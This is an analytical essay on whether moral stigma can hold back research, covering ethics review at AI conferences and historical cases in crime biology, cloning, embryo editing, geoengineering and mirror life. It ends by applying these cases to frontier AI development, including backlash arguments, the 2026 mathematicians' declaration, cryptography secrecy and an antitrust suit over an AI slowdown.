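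There are good replies to these complaints. Scientists have limited time, and rebuilding a worthless classifier takes time away from better research. Once the dataset of autism photographs was known to be worthless, nobody needed to refute each paper based on it. Publication also gives bad methods authority. Alshahrani and colleagues, for example, cited Hashemi and Hall's paper as if it had not been retracted. Disapproval can also improve research. One neuroscientist told Kempner and colleagues that discussions with animal rights activists had changed how scientists everywhere treat laboratory animals.

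These replies justify rejecting bad studies, but not avoiding a whole subject. Bowyer and colleagues had to train their own criminality classifier to show how little its accuracy means. Stigma probably does little harm to researchers like them, whose purpose is plainly critical. It is a greater risk for someone who starts without knowing the answer and might have to report that a disliked method works.

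### Ethics review at AI conferences

Ethics review at conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their work, is a more formal way to raise moral objections. At NeurIPS, one of the largest, a reviewer who sees a possible ethical problem can flag the paper, and specialist ethics reviewers then examine it and suggest changes. Unlike people shunned by their colleagues, the authors can read and answer the objection. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) notes that a separate ethics committee brings more expertise than ordinary reviewers have, but it can delay decisions and will miss problems that nobody flags.

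Rejection on ethical grounds is rare. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues, reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers. The organisers accepted eight papers on condition that their authors made changes, which they all did, and rejected one on ethical grounds. They also rejected a paper from a separate track on datasets, partly for ethical reasons. In May 2026, NeurIPS described ethics review as advisory and said it rejected papers for gross violations only in "rare situations", without giving a number.

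*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from ICLR, another leading conference, whose submissions and reviews are public. Reviewers flagged 107 papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, though the conference also grew quickly. Of the 2,498 papers flagged across those years, 1,857 (74%) were rejected or withdrawn for any reason. Most ICLR submissions are rejected or withdrawn anyway, so ethical objections probably stopped far fewer than 1,857.

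Whether a paper gets flagged for ethics review depends heavily on who reads it. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees as an experiment. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only three in common. Reviewers also failed to flag some papers on biometric surveillance and some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn. The organisers found these late in the process by searching for keywords.

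Nishi and colleagues then traced 446 of the rejected or withdrawn ICLR papers to later versions, and checked whether the authors had dealt with the objection:

| What the authors changed | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the objection | 217 |
| Mainly the wording | 153 |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 |

So in 83% of cases, the research stayed the same. Authors changed the wording of 153 papers, much as NIH applicants replaced "sex workers" with "women at risk". Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. One author told Nishi and colleagues that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".

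The 83% figure probably makes ethics review look weaker than it is. At NeurIPS in 2021, two ethics reviewers examining the same flagged paper both found no problem about 35% of the time, so some of the ICLR authors may have had nothing to fix. Nishi and colleagues also found no confirmed later version of the other 1,411 papers. Some of those authors may have abandoned their projects because of the objection, which would be the most important effect and the hardest to detect.

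In addition, only a paper's authors learn much from its rejection, according to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), an interview study of security and privacy conferences. Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag. They also want a first ethics review early enough for authors to change how they collect data. Both measures would make it harder to escape an objection by resubmitting a paper elsewhere, but neither would affect a company that never submits its work to a conference.

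## How long has moral stigma held back research in other sciences?

The outcry over predicting criminality from faces began only in 2016, too recently to show whether disapproval lasts for decades. Other sciences have longer records. Protesters ended a Boston study of newborn boys in 1975, but criminologists later went back to genetics. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, though the birth of a cloned sheep made it seem possible nearly 30 years ago. Harvard cancelled an experiment on cooling the planet, while a start-up went ahead with releases of its own. Most recently, biologists have turned against building mirror life, which some of them had been trying to do.

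### The biology of crime

About one man in 1,000 has an extra Y chromosome. In the 1960s researchers reported that such men were unusually common in prisons and secure hospitals, and people began to speak of "criminal genes". Stanley Walzer, a Harvard child psychiatrist, wanted to know how boys with the extra chromosome developed. By 1968 he and a colleague were testing newborn boys at a Boston maternity hospital and following those with unusual chromosomes. A federal office for research on crime and delinquency paid for the work.

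Science for the People, a left-wing organisation of scientists, campaigned to stop the study. In November 1974 a group of Harvard and MIT scientists called for it to end, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard MIT Scientists Blast Boston Study* (1974). They feared that parents who knew their son had the extra chromosome would expect him to be troublesome and so help to make him that way. The campaigners also argued, in Science for the People's *The XYY Controversy (Continued)*, that such research blamed people's genes for social problems. They cited a review that concluded that men with an extra Y probably behaved antisocially about as often as other men of similar class and background.

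The review's conclusion was also a reason to continue. Studies of prisoners miss the men who never went to prison. Testing every newborn and following the boys was the best way to learn about those men, so the protesters were opposing the kind of study most likely to clear such men of suspicion.

Walzer stopped testing newborns in May 1975, although no rule forced him to and Harvard's medical faculty had voted to let the study continue. In five years he had found more than 80 boys with an extra chromosome, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ending the Test for Extra Chromosomes*. Geneticists never agreed that the protesters were right. In a 1977 letter to The New York Review of Books, critics of the screening accused John Hamerton, president of the American Society of Human Genetics, of giving a biased account of the dispute and pointed out that he had screened newborns himself.

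The next clash was over a conference on genetic factors in crime, which David Wasserman of the University of Maryland planned in 1992 with a grant from the NIH. Critics called it racist on two cable talk shows, dozens of people rang the NIH to protest, and the agency froze the money, as Down To Earth's *'Racist' conference* (1992) reported. The NIH later withdrew the grant, a small one of $72,000 according to the Los Angeles Times (1995) or $78,000 according to Time's *Seeking The Roots of Violence*. The grant summary on Grantome, a database of research awards, shows that Wasserman planned to invite historians, lawyers and moral philosophers as well as geneticists, so the meeting was to be partly about the dangers of the research.

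Wasserman held the conference in September 1995, three years late and under a milder title. In Undark's *Reflecting on the ‘Crime Gene’ Conference, 30 Years Later* (2025), the Yale biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu recalls that protesters walked into the meeting rooms and challenged the speakers.

Terrie Moffitt of Duke University said in 2011 that for 30 or 40 years most criminologists "couldn't say the word 'genetics' without spitting". That year the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research institute, put the subject on the programme of its annual conference, according to Deseret News' *New look at genetic basis for crime*. An older guide from the institute, apparently written in the 1980s, described an earlier revival, saying that the biology of crime had only recently returned after being in disfavour for most of the century.

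By 2011 researchers had better tools and were looking for ways in which genes and hardship combine, rather than for a single crime gene. The ABA Journal's *Genetic Influence on Criminal Behavior Is Back on Criminologists’ Agenda* describes a study of twins and siblings that counted risks such as delinquent friends and a poor neighbourhood. Genes played no part in violence among boys with none of these risks, but explained 80% of it among boys with at least eight. Such a finding is harder to use against a whole group of people because it gives their surroundings a large role.

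The research is legal and active today. Ogbunu wrote in 2025 that the search for biological explanations of antisocial behaviour "remains intense". Geneticists now use polygenic scores, which combine the small effects of many gene variants into one number. Ogbunu criticises attempts to apply these scores to crime, but he suspects that the provocative framing of the 1992 conference harmed geneticists who had no interest in predicting behaviour.

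### Cloned and edited babies

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. That same year, UNESCO declared that countries should not permit the cloning of human beings, and many countries have banned it. The United States has no federal statute against it, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claims authority over any attempt. A few people have said they cloned a baby, but none has produced evidence.

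Scientists have apparently refrained from cloning people for 29 years, though few people have had much reason to try it. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts, so cloning a person could require many donated eggs and many failed pregnancies. Infertile couples can use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) or a donor instead.

Embryo editing has tested the norm more. It makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the child can pass on to later generations. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists asked what unmet medical need could have justified the experiment, according to Distillations' *The CRISPR Babies* (2025). A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and China later made it a crime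 to implant edited or cloned embryos.

Disapproval did not stop He Jiankui, but his punishment probably deterred others. In Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who edited embryos at a laboratory in Oregon, said that for six years he had seen no sign of anyone pushing the technique towards patients, until several companies appeared in 2025.

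In the United States, the main barrier to starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is a passage of about 100 words in the federal budget. Every year for about a decade, Congress has used it to stop the FDA from considering any trial that involves edited embryos, which makes starting such a pregnancy effectively illegal. The Broad Institute also forbids this use in its licences for newer editing tools.

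Weak demand has made the ban easier to keep. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can create several embryos by IVF, test them and implant a healthy one. Editing would help mainly when every embryo would inherit the disease. One analysis of 19 disorders estimated that such couples account for fewer than a dozen US births a year, or less than one birth in 300,000. The numbers are higher elsewhere, with perhaps 200 couples in this position in India because of the blood disorder beta thalassaemia and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease.

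Many more parents might want a taller or cleverer child. Screening embryos is a poor substitute for editing them here, because it can only choose among combinations of the parents' own genes. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, argued that enhancement was the only real use for embryo editing. Experts doubt editing would work for intelligence, which depends on a great many genes and on upbringing.

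In summer 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie launched the Manhattan Project, the first company to announce publicly that it wanted to create gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). It closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. Tie then started Origin Genomics, which was testing its technique on cells in New York by September (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). She hopes to get round the federal ban through state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments (Center for Genetics and Society, *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*). Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has funded another company, Preventive.

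Embryo editing is also improving. In June 2026, a Columbia University team reported editing human embryos without the chromosome damage that earlier methods caused (Brown, 2026, *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies*). The team used base editing, which rewrites DNA without cutting through both strands. A serious problem is that an edit may still reach only some of an embryo's cells, and doctors can safely test only a few cells before implanting the embryo.

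Stigma still keeps some supporters quiet. In a column reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the writer reported hearing from scientists who privately favoured a more relaxed approach but were mostly too timid to say so. The public consensus may be weaker than it looks.

### Outdoor tests of solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for example with particles sprayed high into the atmosphere. Volcanic eruptions can do this for a while, as scientists observed after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991. In *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), the climate scientist Jessica Wan says the subject was "pretty taboo for a long time" because people thought it would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Opponents also fear side effects on the weather, and a rapid rise in temperature if the spraying stopped.

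Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release small amounts of a substance such as calcium carbonate from a balloon and measure how the particles behaved. Its first flight, planned for Kiruna in northern Sweden in 2021, was meant only to test the equipment. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected to the technology the flight would help develop. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warned of "catastrophic consequences". The project's advisory committee recommended suspending flights in Sweden until the public had been heard, and the Keutsch Group, the laboratory behind the experiment, agreed.

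The balloon never flew. The team suspended work in 2023, and Harvard announced the end of the project in March 2024. In Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024), campaigners celebrated a "defeat" and credited years of international pressure. Frank Keutsch, who led the project, said only that it was time to focus on other research, as quoted in Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*. Both explanations could be true, since years of delay would lead most scientists to turn to other work. Harvard kept its wider programme of solar geoengineering research, according to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*.

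In 2022 Make Sunsets, a small American company, began releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in the Mexican state of Baja California. When SCoPEx ended, the climate economist Gernot Wagner warned that responsible researchers who withdraw leave "ample room for irresponsible actors" (Temple, 2024, *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*). Make Sunsets only partly fits this warning. It started after the Swedish protest but more than a year before Harvard cancelled the project, and there is no sign that it took over Harvard's staff or equipment.

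The field has received much more money since. Stardust, an Israeli-American start-up, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). It says it is doing research and development, not deployment. In Britain, a public funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is spending £56.8 million on a programme that includes a few small outdoor experiments. It also pays for research on who should control the technology (ARIA, 2026, *Who decides?*). This public funding came despite opposition from hundreds of researchers, who had signed an agreement calling for governments to stop funding the field.

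In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) links the new openness to the growing belief that the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C. A month earlier, Gruener's *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (2026) had set out 45 research activities to determine whether anyone could ever use sunlight-reflecting particles responsibly.

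Not all small firms have prospered. Make Sunsets had 13 months of cash left in December 2026, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026). Cost also limits what a lone actor could do. Almost anyone can release a balloon, but the particles soon fall out of the air, so cooling the whole planet would require constant spraying. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) describes research that found rogue players are unlikely to gain control of the Earth's temperature.

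### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each of these molecules. It might multiply unchecked, because antibodies and antibiotics might not work on it and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria might not recognise it. People, livestock, crops and wild species could be vulnerable.

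In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) published this warning in the journal *Science* and urged their colleagues not to build mirror organisms. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and abandoned the work.

An earlier warning, in 1992, had much less effect. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the EU, the United States and China later funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019. By July 2026, no research group was known to be trying to build a mirror organism.

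Institutions have mostly issued further warnings. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a group of international experts, warned that other kinds of research might make mirror life easier to create by accident. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board found that laboratories had already built several of the necessary parts, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. It expected further progress to lower the cost of creating mirror life and widen the range of people who might try. Neither statement is binding, and scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions that June (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*). Others are working on ways to detect mirror organisms (Nield, 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*).

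Scientists have lost little so far by not building mirror cells. Experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years to build one, and the likely medical benefits come from single mirror molecules, which can last longer in the body than ordinary ones and which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. Deciding where to stop is harder. Some biologists make mirror proteins and others are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, both for good reasons, but someone could eventually combine their methods to make a mirror cell. A rule that prevented this might have to restrict useful research, and scientists may be less likely to agree on that.

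### What makes restraint last?

Six conditions seem to help. The table treats cloning and editing separately because their histories have diverged.

| Condition | Biology of crime | Human cloning | Embryo editing | Outdoor geoengineering | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | No | Yes | For disease, but less so for enhancement | No, and demand is growing | Yes |
| Available substitutes | Partly: research on social causes | IVF and donors | Screening, for most couples | Cutting emissions, but too slowly | Single mirror molecules |
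| Costly or rare equipment | No | Yes: eggs, surrogates and specialists | Partly: an IVF clinic | Not for a balloon, but yes for cooling the planet | Yes: nobody can do it yet |
| Visible violations | Yes, if published | Only if someone tests the child | Only if someone tests the child | Small releases are easy to miss | Hard to detect so far |
| Agreement among experts | No | Yes | On safety, for now | No | Very wide |
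| Law that follows the norm | No | In many countries | In most countries | In few places | No specific ban yet |
| How long restraint held | Decades in criminology, with exceptions | 29 years so far | Until 2018; no open commercial push until 2025 | About a year after the Swedish protest | Two years so far |

Four chosen cases can suggest these conditions but cannot prove them. Human cloning meets nearly all six, so it does not show which mattered. Famous cases may also be unusual, because a subject that scientists quietly dropped for good would attract little attention. The restraint on mirror life is also untested, because no one has yet had both the desire and the ability to break it.

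Demand seems especially important in geoengineering, where the physical risks stayed much the same but attitudes softened as hopes of limiting warming faded. Governments also remained interested in the causes of crime, and researchers returned to the subject once they had better tools and a less offensive question. Attitudes to embryo editing could soften too if parents start to want enhancement, which screening can't easily provide.

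Technical difficulty delays research, but the work usually gets easier. The UN board expects mirror life to become easier to create, and one founder of Preventive has estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

Compliance could be worse than it looks, because violations are harder to spot than the famous cases suggest. The world learned about He Jiankui's gene-edited twins and the balloon launches in Mexico partly because the people responsible wanted publicity. An edited child looks like any other, so a clinic that kept quiet might escape notice for years.

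How long a stigma lasts also depends on what experts agree on. The organisers of the 2023 international summit on genome editing objected that nobody had yet shown the technique to be safe and that public debate was unfinished. The safety objection weakens as experiments improve, and Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who helped organise the summit, told Undark that the technology was "definitely getting there". Agreement against mirror life should last longer because experts fear the harm that success would bring. A mirror bacterium that grew well would be more dangerous than one that barely survived.

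Legal bans work only where they apply and for as long as they last. Congress has to renew the American ban on edited pregnancies every year. A co-founder of Bootstrap Bio, another embryo-editing start-up, has suggested running gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Make Sunsets stopped operating in Mexico when the government said it would prohibit geoengineering, but it still launches balloons elsewhere and sells "Cooling Credits".

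## Could moral stigma restrain research on dangerous AI capabilities?

Moral stigma might keep respectable organisations away from a narrow AI capability that has few legitimate uses. It is much less likely to stop companies from making general-purpose AI more capable, because those systems work and customers pay billions for them. Events in 2026 tested parts of this argument. In the most direct test, leading mathematicians condemned the way AI companies were treating mathematics, but the companies kept publishing.

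### Miller's case for a backlash

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has made the most ambitious case for stigma. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), he questioned forecasts of when developers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He thought the forecasters worried about technical difficulty but assumed that talent and money would keep arriving, when an angry public could cut off both.

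Miller expected everyday AI products to cause public anger. Lawyers, accountants and programmers who lost their jobs would have the education and spare time to organise. Sexual chatbots would disgust people, and terrorists or stalkers might use AI to kill. Miller predicted that the public would come to see AI research as evil and AI researchers as tainted. Researchers would leave for fields such as gaming or cybersecurity, and investors would avoid AI as many now avoid tobacco. Banks, landlords and cloud computing companies would turn AI companies away. Governments would find it easier to agree on bans, and ordinary people would report anyone who broke them.

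His most original argument is about talent. He wrote that scientists who study intelligence or sex differences have faced hostility for decades and learned to withstand it, whereas AI researchers are used to admiration and would be easier to unsettle. He may be right, but high pay and admiring colleagues also give AI researchers good reasons to stay.

In the essay, Miller took no position on whether a backlash would be good. In the discussion below it, he hoped for "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for a few decades without anyone attacking researchers. Another participant doubted that anyone could control stigma that precisely. By 2025 Miller was recommending the strategy, and he told an audience of American conservatives that they should stigmatise anyone who helped build AGI. One critic pointed out that if conservatives attacked AI as a left-wing project, people on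 the left might start supporting it.

So far, money and suppliers have moved in the opposite direction from the one Miller described. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The suppliers who expect that money have a strong reason not to shun the company.

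A backlash could also focus on the wrong kind of AI. A reader of *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* on the forum LessWrong predicted that it would, because misuse of narrow AI would cause the outrage while most of the danger lay elsewhere. The EU's 2026 ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images fits the prediction, because it came with no new limit on research into more capable models.

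### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people regularly hold back valuable technologies, though many assume this is impossible. She listed about ten areas that worries about safety or ethics seem to have slowed, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year.

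Grace also argued that people can coordinate without a treaty. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even among those who find them beautiful, because it is not done. A norm can persist after people stop believing in the reasons for it, if they fear punishment for not condemning those who break it. Widespread disapproval of AI research could therefore affect job choices, company policies and national laws without a worldwide agreement. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

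The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected military and industrial cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and put the money into more practical computing. Maas later said the full list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed proper study.

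Maas thinks people underestimate how often technologies are abandoned, because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones that stayed on paper, or assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. This is a fair point, but it is also possible to overestimate the role of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars after 1900 partly to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, when poor batteries could explain much of it. Estimating how often restraint succeeds also requires counting the projects that went ahead despite similar worries.

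Both collections are good evidence that technology can be stopped, but weaker evidence that stigma can stop it. A regulator stopped the strep A trials, and Maas traces many of the military decisions to cost, treaties or quarrels between departments. He finds sincere concern about risk, or about public and international opinion, in only "a few cases".

He was also cautious about applying this history to AI. Restraint had been easier when a technology took a long time to build and earned no money until it was finished, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged all three conditions weak or absent for AI. Public dislike has since grown, at least in the United States. The other two conditions still do not hold, because several companies compete and each new model brings in money.

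### Frontier AI compared with criminality detectors

Institutions lost very little by rejecting criminality-from-face prediction, which probably did not work and had almost no buyers. Harrisburg University, for example, withdrew a press release. By contrast, a company that stopped developing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, would give up most of its future business.

Each new achievement in frontier AI further alarms the people who fear it, but also gives customers another reason to buy the technology.

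Frontier research is easier to restrain in one respect, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of scarce chips that few organisations can obtain, whereas a master's student could rebuild a classifier for sexual orientation. Chinese laboratories used Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres until a US rule restricted this in November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost that access completely.

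Governments can also act against finished models when only a few companies make them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Neither case involved moral disapproval of researchers, but Miller may be right that stigma makes voters and lawmakers more willing to use such powers. Employees also have some power, as Google's staff showed over Project Maven in 2018, although the company went ahead with a similar contract in 2026 despite staff protests. Chip scarcity restrains only work on frontier models, because once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, adapting it takes far less equipment.

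### Would the most careful people leave first?

Grace reports an objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful AI companies, so reckless ones would develop dangerous capabilities first. The same could happen inside a company. Miller expected stigma to drive out researchers "sensitive to social pressure", and those researchers might be the ones who would object to an unsafe release.

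Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 20 of them unusually cautious. Half of the cautious ones leave because of stigma, but only a tenth of the others do. Of the 82 who remain, 10 are cautious. Losing 18% of its researchers should slow the company down, but the cautious share has fallen from 20% to 12%. Whether the public is safer depends on how much influence the cautious researchers had. Nobody seems to have measured this at AI companies, and studies of self-censorship in other sciences do not show that people who give in to pressure are more careful than the rest.

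Grace offers a simple model of competition between companies. Two companies each decide whether to build a powerful technology. Building loses a company one point. A company that builds alone takes ten points from the other, but if either builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both lose ten. Grace set that chance at 50%. In the table below, it is 30%, and any company that builds loses four more points to stigma. Each number is a company's average result.

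| What the company does | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Builds, without stigma | 3 | −4 |
| Builds, with stigma | −1 | −8 |

Without stigma, each company does better by building, whatever its rival does. If both face the stigma, each does best by copying the other, so they can both hold back if they trust each other to do so. If only one company faces it, the rival still builds, and the stigmatised company is better off building too. A stigma that took seven points off that company's payoff from building would make it hold back, and the rival would build alone.

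The numbers are invented, but they show that Alexander's objection depends on stigma being uneven, which it probably would be. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Grace is more hopeful, because countries with very different cultures have become similarly cautious about many risky technologies.

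The effect on careful researchers also depends on what people condemn. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, distinguished between imposing rules on AI developers and getting them to want safer designs. He warned that rules can backfire if the people they target resent them. A ban on flag burning, for example, might lead more people to burn flags in protest. Condemning AI researchers as a group could provoke similar defiance.

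Baum still included stigma among the ways to change what developers want, as long as it attached to AI that is not beneficial. Miller would attach it to everyone who helps build AGI. A researcher who thinks her employer is releasing a model too soon could agree with Baum's kind of stigma and use it in an argument with her managers, but Miller's kind would make her an outcast along with them.

### The mathematicians' declaration

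On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major open problems, but said that companies were damaging mathematics by pushing to solve them as benchmarks, or tests of their models. They saw solving a problem mainly as a way to gain understanding, and said that companies were rushing to announce results without explaining the new ideas properly or crediting earlier work.

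More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* reports that more than 2,100 mathematicians had already signed an earlier statement, the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Terence Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI months before, but by September he was calling it "that infamous advertisement", according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (2026).

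The medallists criticised a practice but did not ask anyone to shun the people behind it. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which other mathematicians had launched around the same time, went further. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 files that it said contained solutions to well-known problems. AHM's *Statements* (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also said that an advisory group on which OpenAI relied for legitimacy had told companies not to test advanced problems on their internal models.

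More results followed:

- On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported. The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.
- On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing conjecture about the limits of computation, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).
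- On 2 December Google DeepMind posted two papers in number theory, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of computer code, with no ordinary paper to explain the ideas, as the medallists had feared. Other mathematicians confirmed the proof with proof-checking programs, but hardly anyone could yet learn why the hypothesis was true.

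Three months is a short time, and the companies had probably started some of this work before September. They might have published even more without the criticism. Still, none of them visibly gave up the practice. The medallists had little power over the companies, which do not need a university's money or a journal's approval. The companies do need mathematicians as employees and partners, but some were still willing to work with them. Many others were using the tools themselves. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

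Experts also disagreed about the criticism. Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, explained his refusal in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind told Proofs and Prompts that the objections "will not age well" because mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. On the same site, the mathematician Levent Doğan agreed that understanding matters most but found it naive to expect companies to share that goal. He added that universities had rewarded researchers for decades for the number of papers they produced.

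The episode counts against the idea that disapproval from respected experts is enough to stop profitable AI research. It is a weaker test of Miller's prediction, because the harm was to a profession and its students. People might react far more strongly to research they thought could kill them.

### Secrecy about code-breaking

AI companies have shown restraint over cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and bank payments. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had restricted access to some of their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They had told the US government about weaknesses that they said posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency wanted both companies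 to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), but the joint statement did not announce a pause.

Moral stigma had little to do with this. Nobody had called the research shameful, and people who find a security flaw usually earn respect by reporting it to those who can fix it. The companies were worried about particular information that criminals could use. Most of the reason for secrecy will disappear once everyone has replaced the vulnerable systems, whereas a stigma against code-breaking would remain. The research can also continue in private, because the restrictions only limit who can see the findings.

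Anthropic did not treat the whole subject as off limits. On 30 November it had published four papers on lattice cryptography, a newer kind meant to resist quantum computers. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one of them described a new attack.

Grace points out that in the 1940s the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues arranged for researchers to withhold nuclear findings that might help Germany. Grace suggests that a journal today could check a result, announce that it exists and record who found it first, but keep the details private. Scientists would then lose less by withholding the details. This could suit a single finding, such as a way to break a code, but it would do little to slow general AI research, because a company can keep its methods secret and still sell the model.

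The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepted the need for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) but opposed slowing the research. Goldwasser argued that nobody can count on discoveries staying inside one country or a few laboratories, so defenders need to find weaknesses that a rival may already know about.

### A lawsuit over slowing down

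Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, even if each company would hold back if the other did. On 18 September 2026, people who paid for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

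These are only allegations, but they give company lawyers a reason to discourage joint promises, and perhaps even public praise for a rival's caution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

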